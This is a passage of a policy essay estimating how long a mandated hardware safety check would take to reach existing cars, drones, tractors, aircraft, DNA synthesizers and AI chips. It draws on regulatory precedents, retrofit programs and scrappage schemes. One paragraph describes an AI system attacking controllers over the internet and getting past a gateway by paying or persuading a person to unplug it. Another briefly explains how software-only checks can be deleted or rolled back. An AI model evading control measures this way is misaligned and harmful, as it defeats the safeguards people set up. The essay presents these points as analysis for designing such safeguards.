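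"Placing on the market" means supplying an individual machine in the EU for the first time. The new rules therefore apply to a robot built in 2028 to an old design. They also apply to a press that has spent ten years in an Ohio factory if a dealer first sells it in the EU in 2028.

An old machine comes under the new rules if somebody substantially modifies it. A substantial modification is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee and that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable and strong. For example, reprogramming a robot to move faster than its maker intended would probably qualify if the factory then had to add a light barrier and rewire the emergency stop. Replacing a worn motor with an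 identical one would not qualify.

Anyone who substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's legal duties for it, including showing that it complies. People who modify their own machines for private use are exempt. The previous directive gave owners no specific guidance on what counted as substantial, according to Controls, Drives & Automation's *Machinery regulation gets an update*. The new definition is clearer, but some factories may leave old machines as they are to avoid these duties.

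Adding a hardware safety check would not normally count as a substantial modification, because a check that works reduces risk. A badly designed one could count if it sometimes blocked a command needed to keep a process safe.

The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital components, treats old products in much the same way. A controller placed on the market before 11 December 2027 has to meet the main requirements only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. Under this act, a substantial modification is a change that affects the product's compliance with the security requirements or alters its intended purpose, even if it adds no physical danger. Routine security updates usually don't qualify. The exception is that, since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report security flaws that attackers are actively exploiting in products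 of any age.

Both laws also exempt some identical spare parts, so a factory can repair an old machine without bringing it up to the new standard.

Nobody appears to have counted how many machines undergo substantial modification. If a safety mandate used the same trigger and owners modified 1 percent of their remaining unchecked controllers every year, coverage would reach 95 percent after about 22 years instead of 23, assuming a mean lifetime of 15 years on the shape-2 curve. Unless owners modify old machines much more often than that, the trigger would do little to speed up coverage.

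### When a rule makes old machines worth more

In *Differentiated Regulation* (1982), the economist Howard Gruenspecht argued that emissions standards for new cars keep old ones on the road. Suppose a standard adds $1,000 to the price of a new car. Some buyers choose a used car instead, and used prices rise. If that raises the value of a repaired old car from $2,300 to $2,700, an owner facing a $2,500 repair would fix the car instead of scrapping it. Old, dirty cars then last longer, and total pollution can rise for a few years before cleaner cars bring it down.

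Economists have since measured how strongly owners respond. *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy* (Jacobsen and van Benthem, 2015) found that a 1 percent rise in used-car prices lowers the scrappage rate by about 0.7 percent. It estimated that this effect would cancel 13 to 16 percent of the fuel savings expected from tighter fuel-economy standards. *Vehicle Lifetime Trends and Scrappage Behavior in the U.S. Used Car Market* (Bento, Roth and Zuo, 2018) found a weaker response of about 0.4 percent.

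Even with the larger figure, a cheap check would cause only a short delay. If a check raised the prices of both new and used cars by 2 percent, owners would scrap about 1.4 percent fewer cars at each age. On the shape-2 curve, that would add about six weeks to an 18-year mean lifetime and less than three months to the wait for 95 percent coverage. A 20 percent price rise would add nearly two years to that wait.

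Automatic braking is much cheaper than either example. NHTSA put the cost of meeting its standard at $354 million a year, or about $22 for each of roughly 16 million new vehicles. Carmakers think the agency underestimated the cost. But even at ten times the agency's estimate, the standard would add less than half a percent to the price of a $50,000 car and delay 95 percent coverage by about two weeks.

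These estimates may not carry over to a check that blocks some of an owner's instructions. An owner who dislikes the restriction might keep an old machine even if new ones cost no more. A DNA synthesizer check that delayed harmless experiments could have this effect, and car prices can't be used to estimate its size.

### Buying before the deadline

Some owners instead replace their machines early, to get one more without the new equipment. American trucking firms did this before January 2007, when emissions standards effectively required a particulate filter on new heavy diesel trucks. The filters raised prices, and buyers worried about reliability. *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation* (Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins, 2018) reports a jump in sales in the months before the deadline and a slump of similar size afterwards.

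Sales of the heaviest trucks fell from about 284,000 in 2006 to about 151,000 in 2007. If early purchases had caused the entire difference, firms would have moved about 66,000 purchases from 2007 to 2006, or 30 percent of a normal year's sales. In the coverage formula, this shift has the same effect as postponing the deadline by 0.3 years, or a little under four months. The true delay was probably shorter because freight business was also weak in 2007.

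When the US Environmental Protection Agency tightened its truck standards again in 2022, it expected a much smaller rush to buy early. It forecast that sales of the heaviest trucks would rise by at most about 2 percent over the eight months before the new rules took effect in 2027. That increase would delay coverage by less than a week.

A rush to buy trucks is limited because firms have only so much use for extra ones and factories can build only so many. The limits are looser for small, cheap equipment. A laboratory could buy several synthesizers before a deadline and store the spares, and a drone dealer could stockpile a year's supply. If a rule exempted everything made before the deadline, that stockpile could meet demand for unchecked drones for much longer than a year.

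### Machines that last longer

Lifetimes have been rising in several fleets even without a new rule. American cars, for example, are getting older on average. Owners scrapped them at an average rate about a fifth lower between 2015 and 2025 than over the previous 15 years, according to aftermarket MATTERS's *Low vehicle scrappage rates to fuel aftermarket growth* (2026). This kept about 22 million more vehicles on the road and accounts for more than two thirds of the fleet's growth. The estimate comes from a single marketing firm, but it fits the low scrappage rates in S&P Global Mobility's and Experian's data.

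In Japan, the average passenger car left the national register after about ten years in 2000 and after more than thirteen by the early 2020s, according to the country's vehicle registration association. Airlines are also keeping their planes longer because new ones are arriving late, and Europeans are using their phones longer.

An extra year of mean lifetime delays 95 percent coverage by about a year and a half only if the old machines, which lack the check, are the ones that last longer. If manufacturers build new machines to last longer, the extra years go to machines that have the check, and the unchecked ones disappear on the old schedule. High prices for new cars do delay coverage, because they encourage people to repair their old ones. Both have probably happened in the United States.

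### Machines that move abroad

Many cars taken off a rich country's register stay in use for years. The UN Environment Programme's *Used Vehicles and the Environment* (2020) counted 14 million used cars, vans and other light vehicles exported by the European Union, Japan and the United States from 2015 to 2018. About 80 percent went to low- and middle-income countries. Dutch inspectors who examined vehicles bound for Africa found that most were between 16 and 20 years old.

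A little under a fifth of the 14 million came from the United States, or about 630,000 a year. That is roughly one in twenty of the vehicles that leave the American fleet each year, so exports have only a small effect on how long vehicles stay in that fleet. The effect on importing countries can be much larger because many of them get most of their cars second-hand.

Suppose every car lasts exactly 18 years. A rich country uses each one for 12 years and then sells it to a poorer country, which uses it for the remaining six and buys no new cars. The rich country then requires a safety check in every new car. After 12 years, all of its cars have the check, but none of the poorer country's cars do. The first cars with the check are just arriving there, and the last cars without it will run for another six years. Across both countries, 67 percent of cars have the check.

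After 12 years, the rich country's own figures would show that all its cars had the check, but the cars without it would all be in a country whose government had never adopted the rule.

Importing countries can refuse used machines that lack the check, much as the EU requires used machinery from outside its market to meet current rules. But the UN report found that about two thirds of the 146 countries it studied had weak or very weak policies on used vehicles.

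### Adding the delays together

The timeline below assumes that a check for American cars becomes law in January 2027, and that car lifetimes average 18 years and follow the shape-2 curve. The first row assumes that every new car has the check from that day. Each later row keeps the earlier delays and adds one more. The times for writing the rule, preparing to comply and extending the deadline come from the automatic braking standard, assuming regulators adopt the proposed extension.

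| Added delay | New cars must comply from | 50% coverage | 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | January 2027 | 2036 | 2055 |
| 2.5 years to write the rule | Mid-2029 | 2039 | 2057 |
| 5.3 years of lead time | Late 2034 | 2044 | 2062 |
| Two-year extension | Late 2036 | 2046 | 2064 |
| Early buying worth 0.3 years | Late 2036 | 2046 | 2065 |
| Scrappage one fifth lower at every age | Late 2036 | 2047 | 2068 |

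The 18-year lifetime already reflects much of the recent fall in American scrappage, so the last row assumes a further fall of the same size. This further fall raises the mean lifetime to about 20 years and adds a little over three years to the wait for 95 percent coverage. The result is approximate because the calculation treats the fleet as if cars had always lasted that long.

If no carmaker adopted the check early and sales stayed near 16 million a year, about 160 million new cars would be sold without it between January 2027 and late 2036. It would then take about 21 years, instead of ten, for half the cars on the road to have the check. Early adoption could shorten that time, as it did for stability control.

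The same delays matter even more for machines with short lives. If small drones last four years on average and have a constant chance of leaving service, replacing 95 percent of them takes 12 years, and ten years of rule-making and lead time would nearly double the wait. For AI chips, ordinary replacement and rapid growth would bring 95 percent of computing power under a new check in about three years. If that rule took as long to take effect as the braking standard may, more than three quarters of the total wait would pass before any chip had to comply.

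## What could cover machines faster than replacement would?

Those dates assume that an old machine stays unchecked until its owner gets rid of it. But owners can add hardware to old machines, governments can pay to scrap them, and some machines already contain parts that a software update could turn into a check. These methods have a mixed record. American owners fitted position transmitters to about half of the country's private and training aircraft within ten years. Replacement alone would have taken about fifty years to reach that share. But thirteen years of rebates for tractor roll bars reached fewer than one in 500 unprotected tractors.

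### Roll bars on old tractors

A tractor that tips over can crush its driver. A rollover protective structure (ROPS), a strong frame or cab around the seat, leaves the driver room to survive. Because it doesn't block any action, it is a precedent for adding hardware to old machines but not for how a safety check works.

Sweden required a frame on every new tractor from July 1959. From 1965, any tractor driven by an employee needed one, however old it was. A third rule extended the requirement to all tractors. *Sweden’s Thirty-year Experience with Tractor Rollovers* (Springfeldt, Thorson and Lee, 1998) reports that this happened by 1981, but *Mitigation of Personal Injuries Caused by Overturning of Farming Tractors* (Springfeldt and Thorson) gives the date as 1983.

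The United States relied mainly on new tractors to spread rollover frames. A 1976 rule required frames only on tractors built after October of that year and driven by employees. It exempted family members, and the government did not enforce it on farms with fewer than 11 full-time workers. As a result, the rule reached only about 8 percent of farms, according to *Tracking the prevalence of rollover protective structures on U.S. farm tractors* (Loringer and Myers, 2008). Manufacturers adopted a voluntary standard in 1985, and nearly all new tractors have had frames since 1986.

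The table combines the Swedish record with American coverage figures from Loringer and Myers and from *Tractors and Rollover Protection in the United States* (Murphy, Myers and colleagues, 2010). The American death rates are the deaths that Murphy and colleagues report, divided by the number of tractors.

| Country and years | Tractors with a frame | Overturn deaths per 100,000 tractors a year |
|---|---|---|
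| Sweden, 1957–60 | 6% | 15 |
| Sweden, 1961–65 | 26% | 9 |
| Sweden, 1966–70 | 49% | 3.6 |
| Sweden, 1971–75 | 68% | 3.5 |
| Sweden, 1976–80 | 80% | 1.4 |
| Sweden, 1981–85 | 88% | 0.5 |
| Sweden, 1986–90 | 93% | 0.1 |
| United States, 1993 | 38% | – |
| United States, 2001 | 46% | – |
| United States, 2004 | 51% | 2.0 |
| United States, 2006 | 59% | 1.6 |

About twenty years after frames became standard on new tractors, Sweden had reached 80 percent coverage and the United States 59 percent. The Swedish figures don't prove that compulsory retrofit caused the gap, because Swedish tractors had working lives of only 15 to 20 years. On the shape-2 curve, a rule for new tractors alone would have produced 93 percent coverage by 1988 if the mean lifetime was 20 years, and 98 percent if it was 15. Sweden's actual coverage that year, with all three rules, was 93 percent.

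Many old Swedish tractors probably stayed on the register long after their working lives. By 1978, owners listed 40 percent of tractors as reserves, which they drove for about 100 hours a year instead of 500. Without the retrofit rules, coverage might therefore have been lower than the calculation suggests. Springfeldt and colleagues don't say how many tractors owners retrofitted, so nobody can use their data to separate the effect of retrofitting from that of replacement.

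The rule for employees may have had more effect on which drivers had a frame than on how many tractors had one. Deaths fell from 25 a year to 9 by the late 1960s, when half of all tractors still had no frame. New tractors were used for most of the work, which would explain part of the fall, and their lower centre of gravity also made them more stable.

Retrofitting the first half of a fleet might save few lives if deaths generally fall in steps as coverage rises, as Loringer and Myers suggest. Swedish death rates barely changed as coverage rose from 49 to 68 percent, and the American rate stayed near 5 per 100,000 farm workers from 1992 to 2004 while coverage rose. But the American rate fell from 5.4 in 2003 to 3.5 in 2007, when coverage was still far below the 75 percent that Loringer and Myers thought necessary. Random variation in a small number of deaths seems to explain the Swedish plateau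 as well as a threshold does.

### Why American rebates reached so few tractors

In the United States, where retrofitting was voluntary, coverage among tractors built before 1985 did not noticeably rise between 1993 and 2001, even though the five leading manufacturers had encouraged dealers to sell frames for older models at cost. Almost all of the growth in coverage came from new tractors.

More generous schemes did a little better. New York paid 70 percent of the cost, up to $600, and ran a telephone line to help find the right kit for each tractor. Farmers retrofitted more than 700 tractors in 34 months, or about 0.9 percent of the state's unprotected ones. A wider scheme that began there reached just over 2,950 tractors in 17 states by 2019, according to the National ROPS Rebate Program's *ROPS Rebate Program Facts* (2020). By comparison, American farms had about 1.7 million unprotected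 tractors in 2006.

Lack of money explains some of this. In March 2025 the National ROPS Rebate Program (2025) had a waiting list of about 2,400. A bill to share the cost of retrofits nationwide was introduced in Congress in January 2026, as reported in *Equipment Manufacturers Applaud Bipartisan Introduction of the Roll-Over Prevention and Safety (ROPS)* (2026). But even free equipment would not reach everyone. In one New York survey 40 percent of farmers, and in a later one 20 percent, said they would not accept a frame at any price. Some orchards and barns have too little headroom for a frame, and many older farmers trust their own skill.

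About 23 percent of callers to the New York line had a tractor that couldn't take a frame, either because no kit existed for that model or because the rear axle was too weak to hold one. Frames can also be installed badly. When engineers inspected 53 that farmers had fitted themselves, they found potentially life-threatening faults in 9 percent, nearly all in the anchoring bolts.

A hardware safety check would probably be harder to retrofit than a roll bar. It has to sit between the command and the motor, so the installer must open the machine, and the owner may have good reasons to remove the check later. Tegmark and Omohundro want tamper sensors that erase the cryptographic keys, but an intruder might be able to reconnect a retrofitted machine's old wiring and run it without the keys. A retrofit gives the same guarantee as a built-in check only if the machine cannot work without the added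 part.

### How aircraft owners met a deadline

ADS-B Out equipment broadcasts an aircraft's position so that controllers can follow it more precisely than with radar. In May 2010 the FAA announced that aircraft would need this equipment in most controlled American airspace from 1 January 2020. The rule applied to every aircraft using that airspace, regardless of age.

Owners of small aircraft waited most of the ten years to install the equipment. By August 2018, only about 40,000 general aviation aircraft had it, out of the 100,000 to 160,000 that the FAA thought might need it, according to AirInsight's *The FAA’s January 1, 2020 ADS-B Mandate* (2018). The number then nearly doubled in sixteen months, to 79,214 on 1 December 2019 (General Aviation News, *Almost 80,000 GA aircraft ADS-B equipped*, 2019).

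According to the FAA's *ADS-B Progress Report* (2019), large airlines had equipped 95 percent of their planes two months before the deadline, and regional airlines 92 percent. The figure was 73 percent for private jets and turboprops, 52 percent for helicopters and 48 percent for piston aircraft. The airlines finished on time, while owners of small aircraft kept installing the equipment after the deadline. By June 2020, almost 100,000 general aviation aircraft had it, according to General Aviation News' *ADS-B installations continue, even in midst of pandemic* (2020).

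That was about half of the active general aviation fleet. New aircraft alone would have equipped about a tenth of it in ten years.

The cheapest units for small aircraft cost a little under $2,000 before installation. The FAA offered a $500 rebate for some piston aircraft and issued 20,000 reservations, worth $10 million if owners claimed them all. That is a small sum for such a large change, so the rebate probably mattered much less than the threat of losing access to busy airports.

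An owner who stayed out of controlled airspace could keep flying without the equipment. Others could request permission between one and 24 hours before a flight, but the FAA did not intend this for routine use. The FAA could enforce the rule because radar still showed aircraft that were not broadcasting, which let it investigate their operators afterwards. Regulators would have no equivalent of radar for finding DNA synthesizers that run without the safety checks.

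ADS-B Out also cannot stop a pilot from deliberately hitting a building, since it only broadcasts the plane's position and the pilot can switch it off. Its success shows that owners will add a device to an old machine when they need it for access, but a device that could override the controls would be far more expensive to fit and certify.

Europe's version exempted the hardest cases, including aircraft first certified before June 1995 and most light aircraft. Such exemptions can make a retrofit order cheaper and more popular, but the exempt machines are then likely to include the oldest and least protected.

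American regulators are still ordering retrofits. In July 2026 the FAA set deadlines for upgrading radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground (Ryan 2026, *FAA Sets Radio Altimeter Upgrade Deadlines*). The deadlines also cover private aircraft. In November, members of both houses of Congress agreed on requirements for ADS-B In, which lets pilots receive the positions of other aircraft (Walsh 2026, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*). They were still negotiating over military aircraft, and the bill may slip into 2027 (Daleo 2026, *Congress’ ADS-B Mandate May Not Happen This Year, Senator Says*). The push for ADS-B In followed a fatal midair collision near Washington in January 2025, five years after the first ADS-B mandate took effect.

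### An add-on for drones

Remote ID is a similar rule for drones. A drone must broadcast its identity, its position and either the operator's location or the take-off point, so that police can find whoever is flying it. The FAA adopted the rule in January 2021. Manufacturers had to comply from September 2022 and most pilots from September 2023. The FAA delayed enforcement for another six months, partly because add-on modules were hard to find.

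The owner of an old drone could attach a Remote ID module, which typically cost between $50 and $300, or fly only at approved sites. Some newer drones needed no extra hardware because their makers switched on Remote ID with a software update. The Remote ID rule therefore reached existing drones about three years after its adoption. If drones last four years on average, replacement alone would have taken about 12 years from the manufacturers' deadline to cover 95 percent of them.

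The FAA set weaker requirements for add-on Remote ID modules than for built-in Remote ID. A drone with built-in Remote ID must not be able to take off if the equipment fails its self-test, but a module only has to warn the pilot, because it has no connection to the motors. A pilot who wants to fly anonymously can also remove the module.

### Should the law force owners to retrofit?

Compulsion reaches the owners who would never volunteer, and for deliberate misuse those owners matter most. It also removes the advantage that a new-production mandate gives to old machines, which can rise in value because they are exempt. And it can be cheap for the public. According to Springfeldt and colleagues, Sweden gave farmers no direct compensation for the extra cost. (Murphy and colleagues credit Sweden with financial incentives as well as legislation, but they were writing from further away and give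 no details.)

Fitting frames to American tractors appears to be worth the cost. Fitting 1.7 million frames at $1,200 each would cost about $2 billion. Overturns killed an average of 76 people a year from 2003 to 2007, and the government's research institute estimated that frames on every tractor would prevent at least 71 percent of such deaths. If the tractors ran for another twenty years, the frames would save about 1,080 lives at $1.9 million each. American regulators commonly value preventing a death at more than $10 million.

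The cost of a retrofit order would fall mostly on the people who can least afford it. In 2004, 67 percent of tractors had rollover frames on farms with sales of $100,000 or more, compared with 40 percent on farms with sales under $10,000. An order would also change the terms on which people bought their machines, and it would effectively ban the quarter or so of tractors that can't take a frame. Retrofitting factory controllers would also mean paying to stop production and test everything again.

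There are no accident records from which to calculate how many lives a check against misuse would save. Its value depends on how likely an attack is and whether the attacker could find an unchecked machine elsewhere. Compulsory retrofits are therefore hard to justify for 289 million cars but much easier to justify for a few thousand synthesizers, particularly if the government pays for the work and buys the machines that can't be converted.

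### Paying owners to scrap old machines

In the summer of 2009 the American government offered $3,500 or $4,500 to people who traded in an old car for a new one that used less fuel. The money was meant to last until November but ran out in August. The scheme removed 677,842 vehicles for $2.85 billion, or about $4,200 each, according to *The Car Allowance Rebate System* (Gayer and Parker, 2013).

That was about 0.27 percent of the vehicles on the road. If every new car had carried a safety check, the scheme would have raised coverage by about as much as 18 days of ordinary replacement.

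Gayer and Parker attribute about 380,000 extra sales to the scheme while it ran. *Subsidizing Replacement of Motor Vehicles* (Canis, 2020) gives a range of estimates from 125,000 to 542,000. Gayer and Parker also find that most of the extra sales were purchases people would otherwise have made within the next year. Economists treat this as a sign of failure, which is fair for a scheme meant to revive the car industry, but what happened to the old cars matters more for fleet turnover. The scheme required dealers to disable the engine of each trade-in and scrapyards to crush or shred the car, which might otherwise have gone to another owner and run for years.

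The average trade-in was 16 years old. On the shape-2 curve with an 18-year mean, a car of that age has almost nine years left on average. The cars people traded in were probably in worse condition than most, so the gain was probably less than that.

A scrappage scheme for safety checks would work best near the end of the changeover, when few unchecked machines remain. In a fleet of 289 million cars, 95 percent coverage takes 28 years. Reaching it in 24 years would mean scrapping about 13 million extra cars, which would cost $54 billion at the price paid per car under the 2009 Cash for Clunkers program. Cars that old are worth less, so smaller payments might be enough. But GAO's *Lessons Learned from Cash for Clunkers Program* (2010) explains that the 2009 rules excluded vehicles aged 25 or more. A similar limit would exclude most of the cars the scheme would need to scrap.

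If the government started paying people to replace their cars before new cars carried the check, it would delay coverage, because people would replace an unchecked car that had nine years left with an unchecked car that had eighteen.

Germany ran a bigger scheme, which subsidised 1.9 million new cars in the same period, equal to about one in twenty cars on its roads. But schemes that large need preparation. American officials expected 3,000 claims a day, received 224,000 in the first ten days, and eventually assigned 7,000 extra people to process them.

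Scrapping gives the same guarantee as a built-in check, because the replacement has one, but only if the old machine is actually destroyed. The transport department's inspector general found that some disposal facilities broke the rules, which made it harder to confirm that they had crushed the cars.

### Switching on hardware that is already there

A software update can reach millions of machines in weeks, but it can activate a safety check only in machines that already have suitable hardware, as with Windows 11.

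Suppose a drone has an ordinary processor and memory that anyone with the right cable can rewrite. An update could make it check for a valid digital signature before every take-off, but the check would run on the same processor it was meant to control. Someone with physical access to the drone could delete the check, reinstall the earlier software, or replace the stored key with their own so that the drone accepted forged permissions.

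Secure hardware prevents these tricks. The first instructions the processor runs, and the key it uses to verify everything else, are in memory that nobody can change after manufacture. The processor won't run software that lacks the manufacturer's signature, and a counter that can only go up stops it from accepting an older version. An update that uses these parts can't add them to a machine built without them, because whoever controls an unprotected processor also controls any software that imitates them.

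As in aircraft, the secure part must also be able to stop the action, so in a car it would need to be in the units that control the brakes and steering.

If the hardware is suitable and the owner cannot refuse the update, a check added by an update can be as good as one installed at the factory. But the manufacturer can also remove it. DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, used to prevent its drones from taking off in certain restricted areas. In January 2025 it replaced that block for American users with a warning they could dismiss.

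Governments could recover much of the time lost in writing a rule by first requiring a secure processor with control over the actuator, and deciding later exactly what it should check. If new cars carried the processor from January 2027 and regulators finished the rule ten years later, an update could activate the check in 51 percent of cars in 2037. Coverage would reach 95 percent in 2055 instead of 2065. Designers would have to guess what the final rule would need, and a wrong guess would leave millions of cars with a useless part. But this may still be the cheapest way to gain ten years, since a secure processor costs little compared with a car.

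### Controlling what an old machine can reach

A factory can protect an old controller, without changing the controller itself, by putting a gateway on its network connection. The gateway is a small computer that reads each incoming message and passes on only those that meet a rule. It might allow commands that set a pump's speed within a safe range and block any attempt to load a new program without an engineer's signature.

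One gateway at the edge of a plant can cover a hundred controllers, but it doesn't stop an intruder who is already inside. A separate gateway for each controller is safer but takes longer to install. A plant could install either type years before its controllers wear out, if the vendor allows it.

A well-placed gateway could be nearly as good as a built-in check at protecting a controller from an AI system attacking over the internet. It gives very little protection from a person standing next to the controller, who can unplug the gateway or connect a laptop directly to the controller. An AI system that can pay or persuade somebody to do this would also get past the gateway.

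Restricting supplies could cover some machines much sooner than the 16 to 23 years that replacement would take. A DNA synthesizer uses up chemicals or enzymes with every job, and a few manufacturers sell them in cartridges made for their own machines. If suppliers sold only to owners of checked synthesizers, a laboratory with six months of stock could run an unchecked one for only six more months. This would work less well for older synthesizers that use standard chemicals, which many companies sell around the world for many purposes. Supply controls also restrict only who can run a machine, so an approved laboratory that diverted its chemicals to an old, unchecked synthesizer could still make whatever it liked.

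Network operators can cut off machines even faster. When American mobile operators shut down their 3G networks in 2022, phones that relied on them stopped making calls. An operator could also refuse to connect cars or robots that lacked a hardware safety check. The machines would still run offline, so this would protect against remote control but do little to stop an owner from operating them locally.

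### Covering the most dangerous machines first

These methods are much more practical when there are few machines and someone knows where they are. Tegmark and Omohundro would start with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, and a government that followed a similar order would not have to wait for cars or washing machines to be replaced.

Suppose a country has 10,000 registered machines of a dangerous type. Their lifetimes average 15 years and follow the shape-2 curve, the total stays constant, and every new machine has the check. Technicians can retrofit 1,500 machines a year. In the third and fourth rows of the table, 23 percent of the machines cannot be retrofitted, as with the New York tractors.

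| Plan | Years to 95% coverage |
|---|---|
| New machines only | 23 |
| Retrofit, if every machine can take the check | 5 |
| Retrofit, if 23% cannot | 15 |
| Retrofit, with the government buying out that 23% over four years | 4 |

In the third plan, the technicians finish their work in less than five years, but the country then waits another ten for enough of the 2,300 machines that can't be converted to wear out. The wait would be shorter if those machines were mostly old, as they probably would be.

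If a retrofit cost $20,000 and a buyout $100,000, the fourth plan would cost less than $400 million, about a seventh of what the United States spent on scrapping cars in 2009. These prices are only illustrative, but the plan would cost less than the car-scrapping program even if they were five times as high.

The United States already does something like this with blood irradiators, hospital machines that contain radioactive caesium, which terrorists could use in a dirty bomb. The government helps hospitals pay for X-ray machines that do the same job, and it takes the caesium away. Congress set a goal of ending the use of caesium irradiators by the end of 2027. Hospitals take part voluntarily, but each caesium machine needs a licence, so officials know where it is.

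DNA synthesizers have no such register, and their number is uncertain. If a country registered 10,000 machines and missed another 1,000, official coverage of 95 percent would really be 86 percent, and the missing machines would include any whose owners had deliberately stayed off the list. Manufacturers' sales records, service contracts and orders for supplies could help find them, and the search could begin before the check was designed.
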